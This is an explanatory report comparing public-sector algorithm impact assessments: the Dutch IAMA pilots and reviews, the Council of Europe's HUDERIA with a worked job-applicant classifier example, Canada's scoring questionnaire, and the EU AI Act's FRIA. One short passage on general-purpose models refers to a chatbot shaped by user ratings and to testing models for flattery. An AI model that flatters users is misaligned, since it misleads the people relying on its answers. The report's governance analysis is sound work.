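In 2023 the interior ministry paid Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, to guide public bodies through version 1 of the IAMA, known in English as FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen pilots. Eight took place in municipalities, two of them in The Hague, and the others involved bodies such as the tax authority, the military police and two provinces. Each pilot had a half-hour introduction, about five hours of sessions and a half-hour evaluation with a standard questionnaire. One facilitator usually led the discussion while another took notes on how it went.

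Participants who had expected little were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and said they better understood why rights and ethics needed discussion. Five hours was ample for many cases but too short for several others, especially if the team still had choices to make. The two groups of facilitators disagreed about how much this mattered. Those from the Rijks ICT Gilde found that there was often only enough time to discuss data quality or performance in the abstract, while the Utrecht team thought organisations should investigate such matters afterwards.

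Some organisations had not considered why they were doing the assessment. They had not established who had asked for it, who would read it, or whether it would inform a decision to go ahead or stop. Their pilots became an introduction to the method. One organisation said defining the purpose properly had taken a long time, and that a clear purpose made the remaining questions easier to answer.

Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and organisations found it hard to get everyone they needed into the same room. In some of the larger groups, a few people did most of the talking while others slowed things down because they did not know the case. One participant had been told to come and did not understand why. But some organisations invited only the people needed to answer the questions, which left nobody to challenge the answers. Straatman and colleagues could not agree on an ideal size,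 though they suggest four to eight.

Outside developers found the sessions instructive but time-consuming, and several wanted to charge their clients for the extra hours. One warned of a "catch-22", because many matters are too unclear at an early stage for anyone to answer the questions properly. Version 2 partly deals with this instance of the Collingridge dilemma by letting a team pause after part 1 or turn an unanswered question into a task, but a team under pressure may not return to those tasks.

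The pilots also showed that testing for rights alone can miss ethical problems. In some cases the system did not infringe any fundamental right, but the discussion raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that a rights test will not automatically reveal such problems, and they rely on a good moderator to make room to discuss them. One organisation had suggested doing the rights analysis first and skipping the rest if it found no infringement, but in these cases that could have ended the assessment before anyone raised the objections.

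Almost all of this evidence is feedback from participants, gathered by the people who ran the sessions. Iris Muis helped write both the IAMA and the report on the pilots. The Utrecht facilitators did not normally have access to the completed documents. The organisations had volunteered and had chosen cases they were willing to show outsiders. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article by Utrecht staff, draws on the same fifteen pilots, so it does not independently confirm the results. The pilot report does not give the number of systems that organisations changed or abandoned. Almost all the algorithms already existed, so the pilots provide little evidence of how well the IAMA works before a system is built.

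### Ten completed assessments

The interior ministry later commissioned Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, to review ten completed assessments from five public bodies, all using version 1. They rated each answer as complete, sufficient (it covered the main points but gave little support for them) or incomplete. They set aside answers they could not read or that did not apply.

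| Part of version 1 | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| What | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| How | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% |

Four of the ten assessments were high quality, with nearly every answer complete and well argued. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords long. The two parts with the most incomplete answers were the ones that depend most on specialist knowledge, one on knowledge of data and the other on knowledge of human-rights law. The same organisations had completed their privacy assessments much more consistently, perhaps because they have years of practice with data-protection law.

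Some answers were weak. When asked about the quality of their data, teams often named the person who checks it without giving the result of the check. They seemed to have no shared understanding of bias, and some apparently thought that good-quality data could not be biased. The cost records behind the care-management score show why this is wrong. When asked about a system's effects on citizens, teams also tended to describe its effects on their own organisation instead.

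In three of the ten assessments, Blijden and colleagues could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. This weakened the rights analysis, since nobody can judge whether a system is necessary without knowing what it is for. Interviewees said their organisations had hardly discussed why they wanted the system before the IAMA began, and by then the algorithm already existed. Good opening questions therefore help little when the meetings start this late.

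Only five of the dozens of organisations invited took part, and they may have sent their better work. The reviewers judged whether the answers addressed the questions and were consistent, but not whether they were true, so a Robodebt official could have scored well with a full and coherent argument for income averaging. The poor documents do not prove that the meetings were useless. All five organisations said that the IAMA had started an ethical discussion, and such discussions had been rare or absent before. But the decision-maker reads the document, so a good discussion recorded only as keywords cannot inform the decision.

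### Does it become a checklist?

Some organisations in the pilots treated the IAMA as a condition for using an algorithm, and feared that staff would write whatever answers would get a project approved. Political pressure may add to this risk. In 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before an agency uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

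Straatman and colleagues reply that the IAMA supports a discussion and does not certify anything. If the team finds that a system is unnecessary or harms rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to change or stop it, but a positive conclusion does not mean that the organisation should go ahead. This is a sensible way to read the result, and it would prevent a manager from using a completed form as proof that a system is safe. However, it does not solve the problem of poor answers. Participants in the pilots often could not tell when an answer was good enough, and no outsider has to check the answers.

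Version 2 responds to some of these complaints. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes a simpler tool with a separate guide, and stresses that it is not a checklist. It has spaces for tasks, which users of version 1 had wanted, and marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act. It is not obviously shorter, though. Blijden and colleagues counted 57 questions in version 1, and version 2 has 68 before the closing part. The part about data and algorithms, which users had found repetitive, fell from 23 questions to 18, while the rights analysis grew from 7 to 16. A team can skip up to 13 of the 68, including 9 on rights if existing law settles the matter.

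Version 2 appeared when the review was nearly finished, so the review does not show whether the changes worked. Blijden and colleagues recommend better guidance on human rights, a shorter IAMA that concentrates on the rights analysis, and a preliminary scan to show whether and when an organisation needs the full assessment. Participants in the pilots had asked for a similar scan. The scan could solve the timing problem if it required managers to answer the questions about the problem and the main goal before approving a budget. Concentrating on the rights analysis is riskier, because three of the ten teams had already failed to explain what their system was for.

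An organisation can also reduce the risk of empty answers without waiting for a third version. Someone outside the project could read the completed document and send back any answer that describes a procedure when a finding is required. This would take an hour or two and would have caught many of the weak answers in the review.

### Why general-purpose models fit poorly

The IAMA depends on a clear purpose, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT can be used for almost anything. If a municipality gives its staff a chatbot without specifying a use, the team cannot tell when the goal has been achieved or whether another tool would do better. Gerards and colleagues advise the team to choose particular uses, such as summarising letters from residents, and to assess each against its own goal. The team should also consider what else staff might do with the model and how to restrict it to the approved uses.

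The other difficulty is that an outside company has usually trained the model. The team can ask the supplier for documents or invite it to the session on technology, but the team will seldom learn what the training data were or what biases the model has. Gerards and colleagues therefore tell teams to assume some bias and concentrate on the model's output, including what happens to people when an answer is wrong. Any bias the team cannot rule out goes on the list of remaining risks for the responsible official to accept or reject.

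This works reasonably well for a narrow use, because staff can compare a sample of the summaries with the original letters, but it does not let the municipality question the model's objective. No public body using GPT-4o in April 2025 could have known how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings, and the company replaced the model without asking its customers to assess it again. Only the developer can review the reward signals before training, though a municipality can test a model for flattery and refuse to use it if it fails.

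## HUDERIA: deciding whether a system should be built at all

Dutch public bodies often began the IAMA when the algorithm already existed, which made it hard to reconsider whether they needed an algorithm. Under HUDERIA, the method in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a team considers whether a system is needed at the end of the first of four stages, before starting a full assessment.

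HUDERIA, the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment, is a Council of Europe method that both companies and public bodies can use. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The general method dates from 2024, and the resource model of February 2026 adds detailed questions for the first stage, context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The later stages are consultation with affected people and others, a detailed risk and impact assessment, and a plan for reducing the harms. Organisations may change the order or use only some of the stages.

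COBRA has four steps: preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage. One example in the resource model is a regional employment agency that uses a machine-learning classifier to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector contracts. The example is a single sentence illustrating a moderate number of affected people, so the other facts about the agency below are assumptions.

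Suppose the agency takes five weeks to fill a post, partly because staff read every application. Its goal is to get suitable people into work sooner. A supplier offers to train a classifier on 50,000 old applications, each labelled to show whether staff shortlisted the applicant. Each year, staff would then read only the 3,000 applications it ranks highest.

### Scoping and risk factors

In preliminary scoping, the team describes the system's purpose and main components, where people will use it, how much humans will intervene, and what data it will process and learn from. The team also identifies who could be affected, what might make them vulnerable, and who is responsible for what. Much of this information can come from existing documents such as the business case. At the agency, the affected people would include the departments waiting for staff, the employees who now read the applications,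 and the 7,000 applicants a year whose applications nobody would read.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of a system or its setting associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The resource model lists 34 of these as questions about the system's field of use, its design and development, and its deployment. The agency would quickly find several that apply. Recruitment for public posts is a high-impact function, and hiring has a history of discrimination, which a classifier trained on old decisions can repeat. Suppose the agency's staff have long marked down people with gaps in their employment, many of whom were ill or caring for relatives. The classifier would learn to do the same, and staff could not correct it because they would never see the applications it had ranked too low.

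Risk factor B.1.1 concerns alternatives to building the system. The team lists other feasible ways to meet the need and compares their benefits and risks with those of the AI system, particularly for human rights. It considers whether existing tools and processes would be enough, whether it has the data and resources for an AI system, and what it would lose by not going ahead. It also considers what kind of problem the system is meant to solve, especially whether it is a social or policy problem. The agency could shorten the application form, hire extra readers at busy times, keep a pool of approved candidates, or automatically check for compulsory certificates. These options also carry risks. A certificate check might wrongly reject a foreign qualification, for example, but that mistake is easier to find than a bias spread across a ranking.

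B.1.1 is the only question under a heading about defining the problem and the outcome. None of the 34 questions explicitly covers whether a model's target variable matches its goal. The closest is about whether the data are accurate, relevant and appropriate for the system's purpose. The agency's shortlisting records could pass that test if the team took the purpose to be predicting whom staff would shortlist, although the goal is to find people who can do the work. The IAMA has the same gap, and the oracle question can fill it in both. The agency might ask, "If we gave this person the contract, would they do the job well?" It cannot answer this from its records for anyone it turned down.

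In the third step, the team maps possible impacts using a list of 17 areas of concern and a second list that matches those areas to sectors. For public-sector employment, the suggested areas are dignity, privacy, equality, freedom of association, labour rights, and health and social security. A team buying recruitment software might not think of freedom of association, but a CV can reveal that someone has worked for a trade union. Teams also record benefits, because a system can distribute them unfairly too.

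### Judging severity and probability

For each impact and each affected group, the team judges the severity of the harm and the probability that it will happen. Severity has three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (including how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people can return to their earlier position, and with how much effort). The team can estimate probability from data, informed judgement or both.

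Suppose 800 of the agency's applicants have long employment gaps because of illness or caring, and a test on old files suggests that the classifier would rank 720 of them below the cut-off. That is 90% of the group, compared with 68% of everyone else. The Council of Europe calls the proportion of a group that suffers a harm its level of exposure. Without this measure, 720 people out of 10,000 might look like a minor problem.

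Missing a short contract is a moderate setback for many applicants but a serious one for someone who has been out of work for a year. It is also hard to reverse, because by the time a complaint succeeds, the contract may have ended and the rejection will have lengthened the employment gap that counts against the applicant next time. Teams are supposed to look for cumulative effects like this, which they would miss if they considered each round of applications separately.

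The Council of Europe prescribes no formula for combining these judgements. A team may use numerical scores, a risk matrix or a written argument, and its choice can change the result. Suppose the agency scores two impacts from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst:

| Impact | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversal | Probability | All four multiplied | Sum of first three × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
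| Unfair exclusion of people with employment gaps | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 27 |
| Unnecessary collection of data about every applicant | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 | 35 |

The first formula ranks unfair exclusion as a bigger risk than data collection, and the second reverses the order. Neither is the single correct formula. The Council of Europe suggests that any method a team chooses may account for grave harm to a few people as well as lighter harm to many. For example, the team can examine any impact that scores very high for scale or difficulty of reversal, whatever its total score.

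### Triage and the zero questions

At triage, the team can skip the rest of HUDERIA if harm is unlikely or insignificant. If using the system would be incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy or the rule of law, the organisation should not build it, and the assessment ends there. If serious harm is possible, the team continues to whichever later stages it needs.

The team also uses six "zero questions" to make a first judgement of whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. The table paraphrases the questions and gives invented answers that would point the agency towards stopping, redesigning or proceeding.

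| Zero question | Stop | Redesign | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system suit the problem better than existing means? | Most of the five weeks goes on departments signing contracts, so faster reading would barely help | Readers spend most of their time on people without a compulsory certificate, whom a simple check could find | The agency has tried a shorter form and extra readers, and reading still causes most of the delay |
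| Will it meet the organisation's needs? | Past shortlisting decisions say little about who did the job well | The ranking is useful for clerical posts only, so the agency limits it to those | In a trial, highly ranked people did better in the job than people chosen at random |
| Will its effects be equitable across groups? | Suitable people with employment gaps rank far lower, and no correction works | Removing employment gaps from the inputs closes most of the difference | Equally suitable people get similar ranks, with or without gaps |
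| Are the data good and representative enough? | Nobody recorded how well people worked, and managers refuse to start | Departments agree to record this for a year before anyone trains a model | Records of performance exist for every type of post and all the main groups |
| Are there enough staff and other resources? | Nobody at the agency can check the supplier's work, and it cannot afford outside help | The agency can supervise the system in one department but not in all of them | Trained staff have time to read low-ranked applications and answer complaints |
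| Where might people use or misuse it? | The region intends to cut the benefits of people with low scores | Scores would stay on file for years, so the agency arranges to delete them after each round | Few people can see the scores, which serve only one round of recruitment |

The Council of Europe does not say how many bad answers should end a project, so the team has to judge how much each one matters. On the facts assumed earlier, the agency should at least redesign its system, because the classifier would reproduce the staff's old preferences and 70% of the applications would go unread. The agency could introduce the certificate check and have staff read every application that passes it. If reading still took too long, the agency could collect evidence of how well people do the job and then assess a new proposal.

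An answer in the last column means the project is worth assessing further, perhaps with a small pilot, but does not permit the agency to launch the system. Some projects should stop even if all six answers are favourable. If the agency wanted to screen out trade-union members, for example, the time saved would be irrelevant.

The team can return to the zero questions after drawing up its plan for reducing harm. The plan should put avoiding a harm ahead of reducing it, and both ahead of restoring people to their earlier position or compensating them afterwards. Before signing a contract with the supplier, the agency can avoid the harm to people with employment gaps by not buying the classifier. A year after launch, it would have to find the people it had wrongly turned down.

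### Who takes part, and when

The Council of Europe recommends involving a multidisciplinary team from preliminary scoping onwards, "as appropriate". The team should include people with and without technical backgrounds. Suggested expertise includes human rights, privacy, data science, dataset management, security and testing. The agency would also need someone who has managed people on short contracts and knows what makes them good at the work.

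The Council of Europe leaves outside human-rights lawyers and affected people until the second stage, consultation, and lets the organisation decide whether to consult them at all. A team should consider hiring outside specialists if the risk factors call for it. It should also consider seeking the views of people who face a disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the system.

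With this order, a team could decide at triage that a system is compatible with human rights and fair to every group before consulting an outside lawyer or anyone from those groups. This matters less if the consultation changes the design and the team then revisits the zero questions. But a team that wrongly finds the risk insignificant may never reach the consultation. Since organisations can change the order, the agency could invite an employment lawyer and a group representing carers or disabled job-seekers to comment on the zero questions before it answers them.

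Before consulting anyone, team members reflect on their own standpoint to find viewpoints the team lacks, a step the Council of Europe calls "positionality reflection". They consider how their background, education, income, work and institution give them advantages or disadvantages, and how this affects their ability to recognise who could be harmed and how. If everyone on the agency's team has had a permanent job since university, they may take an employment gap as a sign of unreliability without noticing that this is an assumption. Private reflection is a weak way to discover assumptions that people have never had reason to think about, so it is more useful if it produces a list of people to invite.

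In the general method, the Council of Europe promised further resources on choosing and involving stakeholders, and on who should be responsible for what. Both were still in preparation in April 2026, according to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), from the committee that now oversees HUDERIA. Committee members wanted more attention to people affected indirectly and more guidance that small companies could use. The Council has since announced that the committee adopted both resources. Resources on buying AI systems, which would help an agency dealing with a supplier, were at an earlier stage in April, as were templates for documenting an assessment.

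In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued guidance on AI due diligence for companies, meaning the continuing process of finding and dealing with harm a business may cause or contribute to. A company first identifies where its risks lie, escalates serious concerns, and consults people before and during projects. Consulting people before a project starts is an improvement on HUDERIA's usual order. A company could use the OECD's approach to decide which of its many activities to examine first, and its teams could use the zero questions to decide about a single proposed system.

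### Voluntary guidance and wide discretion

HUDERIA is not binding on governments or companies. The Council of Europe states that the lists in the resource model are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. An organisation could therefore answer the easy questions, leave out consultation and still say it had used HUDERIA.

HUDERIA's relation to the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, is also unclear. The resource model's preface describes HUDERIA as "not a means for implementing" the treaty. But in comments published by the Council of Europe (2026), the organisation's technology committee calls HUDERIA its "principal operational instrument" for putting the treaty into practice. The two statements are consistent if governments may use HUDERIA to meet their obligations but do not have to. Countries that join the treaty must still meet its requirements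 for managing risk.

Voluntary guidance such as HUDERIA can suit many legal systems, as well as organisations that could not manage a long compulsory procedure, and it can change quickly as the technology does. It can help an organisation that wants to know whether to build a system, but it gives nobody the power to stop an organisation that does not want to know. Canada and the European Union have made some assessments compulsory, as the next section describes.

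The wide discretion is a problem even for a sincere organisation. The project team can choose how to score risks, whether to consult affected people and how to interpret the answers, and its members may want the project to go ahead. In the scoring example, a team that tried both formulas could keep the one that made its main problem look smaller. Robodebt's officials could have answered the first zero question by pointing to their backlog and slow manual checks.

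The Council of Europe has good reason to leave the scoring method open, because a universal formula would add up very different harms and could make guesses look precise. But an organisation can limit its own discretion by choosing a method before it scores anything, writing down which answers would make it stop, and giving the triage decision to someone who does not depend on the project. For instance, the agency could decide in advance that it will not rank applicants unless it has evidence of how well people do the job.

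### Can a right be weighed as a risk?

A more basic objection is that HUDERIA treats rights as risks to be weighed against benefits. An applicant's right to equal treatment is a claim against the agency, and the agency cannot cancel it by showing that 9,000 other people got a faster reply. Human-rights law allows limits on many rights, but only if the interference passes the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality described earlier. A general comparison of benefits and risks skips the first two tests. It can also include benefits unrelated to the reason for the interference. The zero questions expressly allow a team to count social benefits beyond the system's primary purpose.

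HUDERIA's defenders can point out that triage considers incompatibility with human rights as well as the balance of benefits and risks, so a favourable balance should not be enough to justify an unlawful system. They can add that the Council of Europe took the severity criteria partly from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies use severity to decide which harms to deal with first. Ranking harms this way does not imply that the lesser ones are acceptable. A team with limited time can sensibly start with the most serious and least reversible harms.

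These are good replies to the claim that HUDERIA lets any right be traded away for benefits. They are less convincing about how a team would apply it. HUDERIA gives the team six questions for comparing benefits and risks, but its incompatibility test has no questions or procedure for deciding whether a system is incompatible with a right. A team without a human-rights lawyer will probably spend its time on the comparison and may assume that a system with large benefits must be compatible.

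Asking the legal questions first can correct this. At the agency, a lawyer would ask whether the law allows it to reject people because of a score, then whether a milder method, such as the certificate check, would work nearly as well. The agency would compare the remaining benefits and harms only if the classifier passed both tests. If the certificate check is enough, the classifier fails the necessity test, and nobody has to decide how many saved hours are worth one unfair rejection. The IAMA is stronger here because it has a lawyer establish the legal position before the team weighs the remaining benefits and harms.

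### Evidence from use

Most of the published experience with HUDERIA comes from training. Participants spend two days applying it to a model case, which the organisers keep general enough that no country can be identified, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy*. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* reports that about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil-society representatives attended the first such event, in Strasbourg. In November 2026, local and regional authorities from 18 countries attended another in Paris. Its aims were to test the method on an important local use of AI and to learn how to adapt it for local government, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*.

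At the April 2026 meeting, several organisations applying for observer status told the committee that they use HUDERIA or draw on it, and representatives of South Korea and Egypt stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with models like it. This shows that people find the method relevant. But a two-day exercise on an invented system cannot show whether an organisation would give up a real one, because in an exercise nobody has promised savings to a minister or signed a contract with a supplier. Better evidence would come from following real proposals through triage and recording how many the organisations stopped or redesigned, and the reasons they gave. Outsiders have examined ten completed IAMA assessments, and HUDERIA needs a similar review that begins before the systems exist.

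## When the law requires an assessment: Canada and the European Union

HUDERIA is voluntary, so an organisation can ignore it or use only parts of it, but binding rules require Canadian federal departments and many organisations in the European Union (EU) to assess certain systems. The rules differ most in their timing. A Canadian department must explain at the start of design why it wants a system. In the EU, an organisation that uses such a system must assess its effect on people's rights before first use, which may be years after a developer chose the objective. Other EU duties apply to the developer earlier, but they concern the data and the design more than the goal.

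### Canada: a questionnaire at the start of design

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and was last amended in June 2025. It is an internal policy, not a statute, so it binds federal departments but not companies or provinces. It applies to decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only support such decisions. The definition of these systems in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that follows fixed rules, so a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt would have needed an assessment.

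The department uses an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, tells departments to complete it at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The second time, the department checks that its answers match the system it built and publishes the results. It must also review the results on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

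Even earlier, at the concept stage, the department must consult its own lawyers. Robodebt's officials apparently drafted their proposal without doing so. The Canadian rule would have required them to consult lawyers, although managers could still have left averaging out of the discussion. The Secretariat's guidance reduces that risk a little by suggesting that departments ask whether they have the authority to proceed.

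### Questions about purpose and data

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions a department answers. The department first selects its motives from a list that includes clearing a backlog, improving decisions, cutting costs and using "innovative approaches". It then describes what the people it serves need and how it knows, any trade-offs between their interests and the programme's objectives, and how the system should change performance against existing targets. It also states whether it considered alternatives without automation, why it preferred automation, what would happen without the system, and whether the project needs new legal authority.

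A department that answers these questions at the start of design can still change its mind, which most of the Dutch teams could not easily do. But a poor answer has little consequence. A department that has considered no alternatives can say so and continue. The questions about motives, alternatives and legal authority belong to the project area, which can contribute at most 22 of the 169 risk points. The scoring table counts only ten questions in that area, while the 2025 text has twenty, not counting administrative details, so about half the answers presumably add no points.

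The department states who collected the training and input data and how. It also judges whether the training data represent the people it serves and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. It may answer "unsure" to either question if it explains why. It also has to say whether it will check for variables that act as proxies for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

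As in the IAMA and HUDERIA, no question covers the other kind of proxy, a target variable used in place of the goal. A health department using the cost score could discover that past bills partly reflect race and remove them from the inputs, but still predict cost.

The questionnaire would have dealt better with Robodebt. Officials would have had to describe where the income data came from and what the software did with them, and publish the answers before launch. The Australian Council of Social Service could then have objected before the launch instead of after it. However, a department only has to publish before the system goes into production, which could mean the day before. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the Directive's challenges and risks.

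### How answers become an impact level

Suppose a federal department wants software to recommend which disability-benefit claims to approve. The questionnaire awards points in six areas and adds them up. The maximums below are current, and the department's points are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Department's points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
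| Impact | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The department can also earn up to 77 points for consultation and for measures such as bias testing, audit trails and a way for people to challenge decisions. If it earns at least 80% of these points, meaning 62 or more, the risk score falls by 15%.

With 61, the project's risk score stays at 90, or 53.3% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. With 62, the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45.3%, and the project drops to level II. The next table shows some of the requirements for each level under the Directive's 2023 text. Under the Secretariat's 2026 guidance, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

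| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | Who makes the final decision about a person | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human must | The department's most senior civil servant |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human must | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

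A single mitigation point therefore decides whether the department may let software reject a disability claim without a human decision. At the design stage, many mitigation questions concern what the department will do later, so it can earn that point by promising to act. It must answer the questions again before production, but by then it may have built a system with no place for a human decision-maker.

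Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn none of those 10 and still qualify for the deduction with 62 of the other 67. It would have to explain in the questionnaire why it will not consult the people whom the system affects most, and readers could judge that explanation when it is published.

Missing information is a bigger problem, because the Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk, especially at the first assessment, when the department knows least. If answers worth 15 risk points are still unknown, the disability project starts with 75 points, or 44.4%, and the department plans for level II. It may learn only at the second assessment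 that the project belongs at level III. Giving unknown risks the highest score would make departments find the answers sooner.

### Who reviews the answers

Peer reviewers may come from another public body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary. These rules bring in independent expertise, but the review again only has to be finished before the system goes into production. A reviewer who first sees the disability software when it is nearly finished can test its accuracy and fairness, but will struggle to persuade the department that longer opening hours would have helped claimants more.

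The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that reviewers examine the questionnaire answers and supporting documents as well as the system. Reviewers could then challenge the stated reasons for automation, though still late in the project. The only experts a department must consult at the concept stage are its own lawyers. The Secretariat recommends that departments involve diversity and inclusion specialists when completing the questionnaire, but does not require an ethicist or an outside human-rights specialist.

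Level I projects need no peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning project that helps manage employment-insurance work shows a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, under an older version of the scoring. This placed the project at level I, so it also needed no public notice or analysis of its effects on different groups. The low level may well be right, since the project concerns how staff organise their work. But the department's own answers determined whether an outsider would check them, so an answer that wrongly lowers a score can also remove the review that might have caught the error.

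### Is the score falsely precise?

A result of 53.3% is a sum of points whose weights officials chose, not a measurement of harm. Officials have also changed the questions. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the team responsible calls the assessment a work in progress. Revisions are reasonable, but they mean that a system's percentage could change even if the system itself is no safer or more dangerous.

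Adding the points together can also hide a grave harm. A system that received every available point for its impact and for the type of decision, but none in the other four areas, would score 60 out of 169, or 35.5%. That is level II, officially a "moderate impact". A real system would almost certainly receive points elsewhere, especially for personal data, but the example shows that devastating consequences for individuals are not enough by themselves to reach level III.

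The questionnaire's defenders can reply that the score does not need to measure harm exactly, because it only has to sort projects into four broad groups to decide how much scrutiny each deserves. A fixed formula also prevents the manipulation that HUDERIA allows, where a team tries two scoring methods and keeps the more convenient one. Every Canadian department uses the same weights, and outsiders can compare the published results.

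This is a good defence of using a score for triage, but not of the sharp boundaries. The disability department has almost the same evidence with 61 mitigation points as with 62, and its software could do the same damage either way. The Secretariat could keep the formula but assign projects near a boundary to the higher level. It could also set a minimum of level III for any system with a very high impact on people's rights, whatever its total score.

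Even an accurate score may not change a project. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a research paper on impact assessments, stresses that an organisation can write an assessment without making any change that reduces harm, unless an outside body can hold it to account. In Canada, the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break the Directive. But no score on the questionnaire requires a project to stop, and even a level IV system may go ahead if ministers approve it. A committee of ministers also approved Robodebt, though the submission it relied on left out the averaging.

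### What is known about compliance in Canada

Most of the evidence is indirect. Kaye lists Canada's employment and transport agencies, veterans' department and federal police among the bodies that have assessed systems with the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a guide written to improve the consistency and quality of departments' answers, which suggests that officials thought both could be better.

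According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the first version of the government's register of AI systems from published assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The assessments alone evidently did not give them a complete list, so an outsider who wants to know what the government is building cannot rely on them. This does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the Directive does not cover systems that play no part in decisions about people.

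These sources show that assessments happen, but not whether the early questions ever led a department to abandon or redesign a project. Comparing each department's first answers with its second would show what changed during development, but departments have to publish only the final results.

### The EU: an assessment before first use

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a duty of deployers and must come before deployment, according to *Article 27* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online copy of the rule.

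Public bodies, and private organisations providing public services, must do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if they use an AI system for one of the purposes the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, marking exams and scoring people's credit. Banks and insurers must also do a FRIA if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. A public employment agency that uses AI to rank applicants therefore needs a FRIA, but an ordinary company using the same software does not.

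The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, however much harm those rules do. Canada's Directive and the Dutch IAMA are broader in this respect.

In the FRIA, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. The deployer also identifies the specific risks of harm to those groups, explains how people will oversee the system, and sets out what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how anyone can complain. It sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market. The duty applies to the first use, and a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. If circumstances change, the deployer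 updates the assessment.

The list does not include whether the organisation needs the system, whether something simpler would work, or whether the goal is legitimate. The provider has already defined the system's intended purpose, and the deployer describes how it will use the system in line with that purpose. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them before the system is used. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, also question whether the assessment model protects people adequately, arguing that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

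*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before deployment. On this reading, a government could require its public bodies to justify their goals before buying an AI system. It could not add similar duties for providers, because the Act makes providers' duties uniform so that products can move freely across the EU.

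### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Article 27 covers only the listed uses, so the first compulsory FRIAs are due in December 2027, and there is no evidence yet on how well organisations comply.

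Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

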